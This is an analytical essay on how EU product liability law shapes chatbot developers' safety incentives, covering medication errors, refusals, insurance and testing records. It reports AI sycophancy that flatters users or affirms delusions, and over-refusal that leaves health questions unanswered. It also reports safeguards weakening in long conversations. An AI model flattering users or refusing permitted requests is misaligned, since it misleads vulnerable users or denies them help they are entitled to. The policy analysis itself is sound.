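Reputation pushes developers to fix faults that users easily notice, such as flattery. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, without a court order. Reputation works less well when a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, because nobody notices that from ordinary use.

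New legislation could fill part of the gap. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, but as described, it would not help someone who took the wrong painkiller.

If courts apply the exclusion to text that software merely displays, as the European Law Institute proposes, a company could reduce its exposure by training its chatbot to quote web pages word for word. This might reduce hallucination, but the chatbot could no longer tailor its answers to other medicines the user has mentioned, which is one of its main advantages over a leaflet.

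### Paying for every injury or only for avoidable ones

Under the behaviour reading, the company pays for injuries caused by any kind of answer the public need not accept, whatever it did to prevent such answers. It therefore saves money with each dangerous answer it eliminates. A court would not weigh the useful answers lost in the process, so the law by itself favours safety at almost any loss of usefulness. Only customers give the company a reason to keep the chatbot useful.

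The comparison reading can give a company a stronger reason to invest in safety than the behaviour reading does. Suppose three in ten injured people would win their claims, so the company's bill is €360,000. Under the behaviour reading, the extra training saves half of that, or €180,000, because the company still pays for the injuries that remain. Under the comparison reading, the chatbot is no longer defective once the company has taken every worthwhile precaution, so the training saves the whole €360,000, which is more than it costs.

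Claims are probably harder to win under the comparison reading, and if so, the advantage disappears. If only 15% of injured people could prove that a safer design was feasible, the bill would be €180,000 and the training would again cost more than it saved. The comparison reading also gives a company no legal reason to go beyond the standard, since it owes nothing for the injuries that remain.

The standard depends partly on what rivals do, so a company has reason to test its model against theirs and adopt any cheap safeguard they already use. A company that is ahead may gain by publishing its methods, because rivals that ignore them become easier to sue.

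Under the comparison reading, a company also benefits from keeping good records of trade-offs. If it tested a drug check and rejected it because it blocked 200,000 harmless questions, a dated report with the figures could be its best evidence. If the record is instead a message reading "skip it, hurts engagement", that message would be the claimant's best evidence.

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, make a broader case for liability, arguing that it pushes companies to know what went into a model and how to retrain it after something goes wrong. Without that knowledge, a company that learns of the warfarin error can filter out one answer but may not be able to remove the tendency behind it. They also warn that retraining can be worthwhile for society but too expensive for the company, as in the first row of the table.

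### Finding defects and fixing them

A narrow development-risk defence rewards broad testing, because a company gains nothing by leaving a failure undiscovered if it must pay for failures that available methods could have revealed.

A broader defence, available whenever no one could have discovered the specific failure, would slightly discourage research into new testing methods. A company that invents a way to find hidden faults makes those faults discoverable, and so gives up the defence for its own models. Under a narrow defence, the company loses almost nothing by inventing the method, because it was unlikely to be able to use the defence anyway.

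The defence also rewards quick correction, because new findings count against the company for as long as it controls the chatbot. In the invented example, each month of delay leads to 2.5 more injuries and, if one in five injured people wins, costs the company another €20,000 in compensation. But an untested fix can introduce a new defect, for which the company is also liable. The best response is usually to block the dangerous answer with a filter at once and take longer over retraining.

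### Teaching models to admit uncertainty

Tests that reward guessing are one reason models hallucinate, and liability works in the opposite direction for some questions. Suppose the company gains g from giving an answer, through subscriptions or advertising, and expects to lose ℓ in compensation if the answer is dangerously wrong. Answering pays only if the chance of a dangerous error is below

g / (g + ℓ)

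If a dangerous error has a one-in-ten chance of causing injury, an injury has a one-in-five chance of leading to a successful claim, and the award is €40,000, the expected liability per error, ℓ, is €800. If an answer is worth €0.08 to the company, the chatbot should answer only when the chance of a dangerous error is below about 1 in 10,000. For a question about a medieval battle, ℓ is practically zero, so the Directive gives the company no reason to discourage guessing.

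This caution can leave half of all questions unanswered, as OpenAI's comparison of two of its models showed, so a company would probably limit it to topics such as medicines. But a model's own confidence probably cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Looking up well-known drug interactions in a database would probably be more reliable.

The 2025 Model Spec gives wrong medication doses as an example of a mistake by a well-meaning assistant, and lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. Both readings would reward expressing uncertainty, the behaviour reading because fewer people get hurt, and the comparison reading if rivals do it or a claimant can show that it works.

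### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has published detailed results for one way of making models handle risky requests more consistently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how the company changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either complied or refused, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in blunter words.

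The new method judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses and a grader scores them. The score is

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both factors run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's safety rules gets 0 for safety, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns very little, because it helps nobody.

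Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 points when it was malicious. In the controlled comparison between the smaller models, the new method improved safety when intent was unclear and roughly preserved it elsewhere, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about crime.

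People then compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, trained to refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On questions about biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

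These results should help claimants under the comparison reading. The published method improved usefulness without an overall loss of safety, which undercuts the argument companies often make that a safer model would have to be less useful. A company that releases a chatbot in 2027 with only refusal training would have to explain why it didn't use something similar. But the evidence is limited because OpenAI tested its own method, and the prompts concerned crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, not medicines or suicide. The results also don't guarantee that later versions will be as careful, since GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions about suicide directly far more often than GPT-5 did.

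The reward formula also fits the comparison reading better than the behaviour reading. Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.5 and 1. The full answer earns the higher reward, 0.6 to 0.5, because its extra usefulness outweighs its extra danger. A court applying the comparison reading might accept that trade-off. Under the behaviour reading, the company gets no credit for usefulness when the answer injures someone, so it would want a heavier penalty for borderline answers.

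Liability and training incentives differ most clearly on bare refusals, which receive almost no reward under OpenAI's formula but create almost no liability outside emergencies. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer the training method that OpenAI abandoned.

A compromise may be possible. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which also describes refusal-centred safety training as shallow and brittle, aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests are refused. The model would still not give the man in Munich a dosing schedule, but it would explain why and tell him to ask a pharmacist.

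### Approval ratings and long conversations

To reduce sycophancy, a company could give users' ratings less weight in training or add Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. The Directive gives it little reason to do either. Suppose a patient whose psychosis worsened would be owed €100,000 but has only a 2% chance of proving causation, while a patient with a bleeding ulcer would be owed €40,000 and has a 20% chance. Preventing the first injury saves the company €2,000 on average, and preventing the second saves it €8,000. Many customers also like agreeable chatbots, so the company has a commercial reason to keep the sycophancy.

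The behaviour reading would make the defect easier to prove but not the causal link, so the expected cost stays low under every reading.

The cheapest way for a company to respond to the law would be to train its chatbot to contradict users who describe delusions or plan to stop taking medicine, and leave the rest of its flattery alone. Someone who loses a friend or his savings because a chatbot praised his plans has no claim under the Directive, so the company would save nothing by correcting that kind of flattery.

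Testing long conversations is more expensive than testing single messages. A thousand simulated conversations with 50 replies each produce 50,000 replies, more than the 30,000 answers in the largest study of chatbots and suicide. The model also has to process more history with each reply. The tests need a stand-in for the user too, usually another language model, which may be poor at imitating a frightened 15-year-old.

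Sampling real conversations is a partial substitute. Kretschmer and colleagues point out that rare failures are hard to find even in a representative sample, so human reviewers mainly catch systematic problems. A company would do better to search for conversations with signs of risk, or to have a separate program reread the whole conversation at intervals.

The readings differ more on long conversations than on sycophancy. If no company tests long conversations properly, comparing companies reveals no defect, but under the behaviour reading the company is still liable. A narrow development-risk defence adds to the pressure on companies, because researchers and OpenAI have already reported that safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on.

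### Harms that cost the company nothing in court

Over-refusal is rarely a defect, because the Directive protects safety, not usefulness. A company can therefore expect to pay less compensation if its model declines more health questions, though the people who get no answer are worse off. Competition limits this for paying customers, who can cancel, but it protects free users less, since losing them may even save the company money. Free users may also be the least able to pay for a doctor.

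Under the comparison reading, a court can count these lost answers when it decides whether a safer design was worthwhile. That protects a company that chose to answer more questions. But it gives nothing to the user whose question went unanswered, so the company still has no legal reason to avoid unnecessary refusals.

Financial and legal mistakes create a similar distortion. Suppose the chatbot's bad advice on tax and investments costs Europeans €50 million a year, compared with €1.2 million for the injuries it causes. The Directive would not make the company liable for any of the €50 million. If the company had a fixed budget for reducing errors and considered only the Directive, it would correct its advice on painkillers before its advice on pensions. Contract law might cover some of the financial losses, if the company's terms do not exclude liability for them.

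Some safeguards protect people regardless of which losses the law covers. An AI agent trained to ask before deleting files will ask about a translator's invoices as well as her family photographs, although the Directive covers only the loss of the photographs. The distortion is greatest where a company can separate covered topics from uncovered ones, as it easily can with medicines and pensions.

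### Whether to write the test down

If a company records that its chatbot approved taking ibuprofen with warfarin in 3% of tests, the man's lawyer will ask for that record. The company could avoid having a record to disclose by never running the tests, or by running them and discussing the results only by phone.

This distortion is probably strongest under the behaviour reading, because a claimant can use the company's records to prove a dangerous tendency, but the company can't use them to defend itself by showing that no better design was available. Under the comparison reading, the company may be able to use the same records to justify its choices, so it has more reason to keep them.

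Avoiding evidence is risky under either reading. A company without test results would have little evidence to rebut a presumption of defect or prove the development-risk defence. Outsiders can test the chatbot themselves, so the court might see only the claimant's figures. The makers of the most capable models also can't stop testing, because the AI Act requires them to assess systemic risks.

Companies may cut back on public disclosure more than on testing. OpenAI's detailed account of its GPT-4o update could help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it would also help a claimant's lawyer. In 2027, a company advised by lawyers might fix a similar problem just as quickly but publish very little about it.

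### Evidence from aircraft, implants and other products

Economists have studied the effects of product liability in other industries for decades, mostly in the United States. In 1993 Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore reported that manufacturers with low to moderate liability costs spent more on product research as those costs rose, but that very high costs reduced this spending. Awards are generally lower in Europe, so liability is less likely to discourage research at most companies there.

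The market for medical implants is a closer parallel to the market for language models. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened after US lawsuits over jaw implants reached the companies that had supplied the plastic. Large suppliers became unwilling to sell to implant makers, because selling them a small amount of cheap material now carried a large legal risk. Patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

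A large AI developer could make the same decision. If a small company with a therapy app pays €20,000 a year for access to a model, and one successful claim could cost the developer €500,000, the developer might stop serving such apps. This would prevent some injuries but could also deprive patients of useful apps. The developer has options that a plastics supplier lacked, because it can monitor how the app uses the model and update the model after the sale.

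The evidence on safety is less encouraging for supporters of liability. A 1994 American law ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the risk of an accident fell when an aircraft passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Chatbot users have less scope to take care. A pilot can inspect an aircraft or cancel a flight in bad weather, but the man in Munich cannot tell that an answer is wrong by looking at it.

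In 2010 the law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that for widely sold products, liability may add too little safety to justify its legal costs, since regulation and reputation already give companies much of their incentive to make products safe. Their argument is weaker for chatbots, because reputation does little to prevent rare errors that nobody traces to the chatbot, and the AI Act has few specific rules on what a general chatbot may tell a patient.

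### How insurers treat AI in 2026

Insurance affects these incentives because it can turn an uncertain future claim into a premium the company pays now. If the insurer charges less for a safer model, the savings may cover the cost of the extra training before anyone sues. In 2026, however, many insurers are deciding whether to cover AI at all.

Ordinary business insurance policies used to cover losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced an optional clause excluding bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. If the company that sold the warfarin chatbot had a policy with this clause, it would have to pay the man out of its own funds.

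Insurers have little loss history to price from, and one fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons's example is a miscalibrated AI camera on a production line, which could approve thousands of bad units before anyone noticed. A language model poses the same problem on a larger scale, since all its users share the same model. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict the yearly total fairly well, but one bad update to a model could cause a thousand injuries in a week.

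In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients had not checked whether they were still covered. The market has no common standard yet. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split among insurers and a risk of disputes where policies do not mention AI.

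The largest developers face the same limits. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its planned share sale, warned that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning concerns disasters far larger than an individual injury, but the company's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it may delay or cancel a release that needs more testing, and that this could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

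The lack of insurance may strengthen a large developer's incentive to train safer models, because the developer pays claims from its own funds, but it can have the opposite effect on a small app maker. A company with €500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, whether its chatbot causes €1 million or €10 million of harm, so it has little financial reason to prevent the larger harm.

The man could then claim compensation from the developer of the model inside the app, provided the model made the app defective. This gives developers a reason to check which companies they supply and to insist on safeguards in their licences. If the developer has a defence or is exempt, the man may get nothing. Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate people through national schemes when the liable company is insolvent, but does not require them to.
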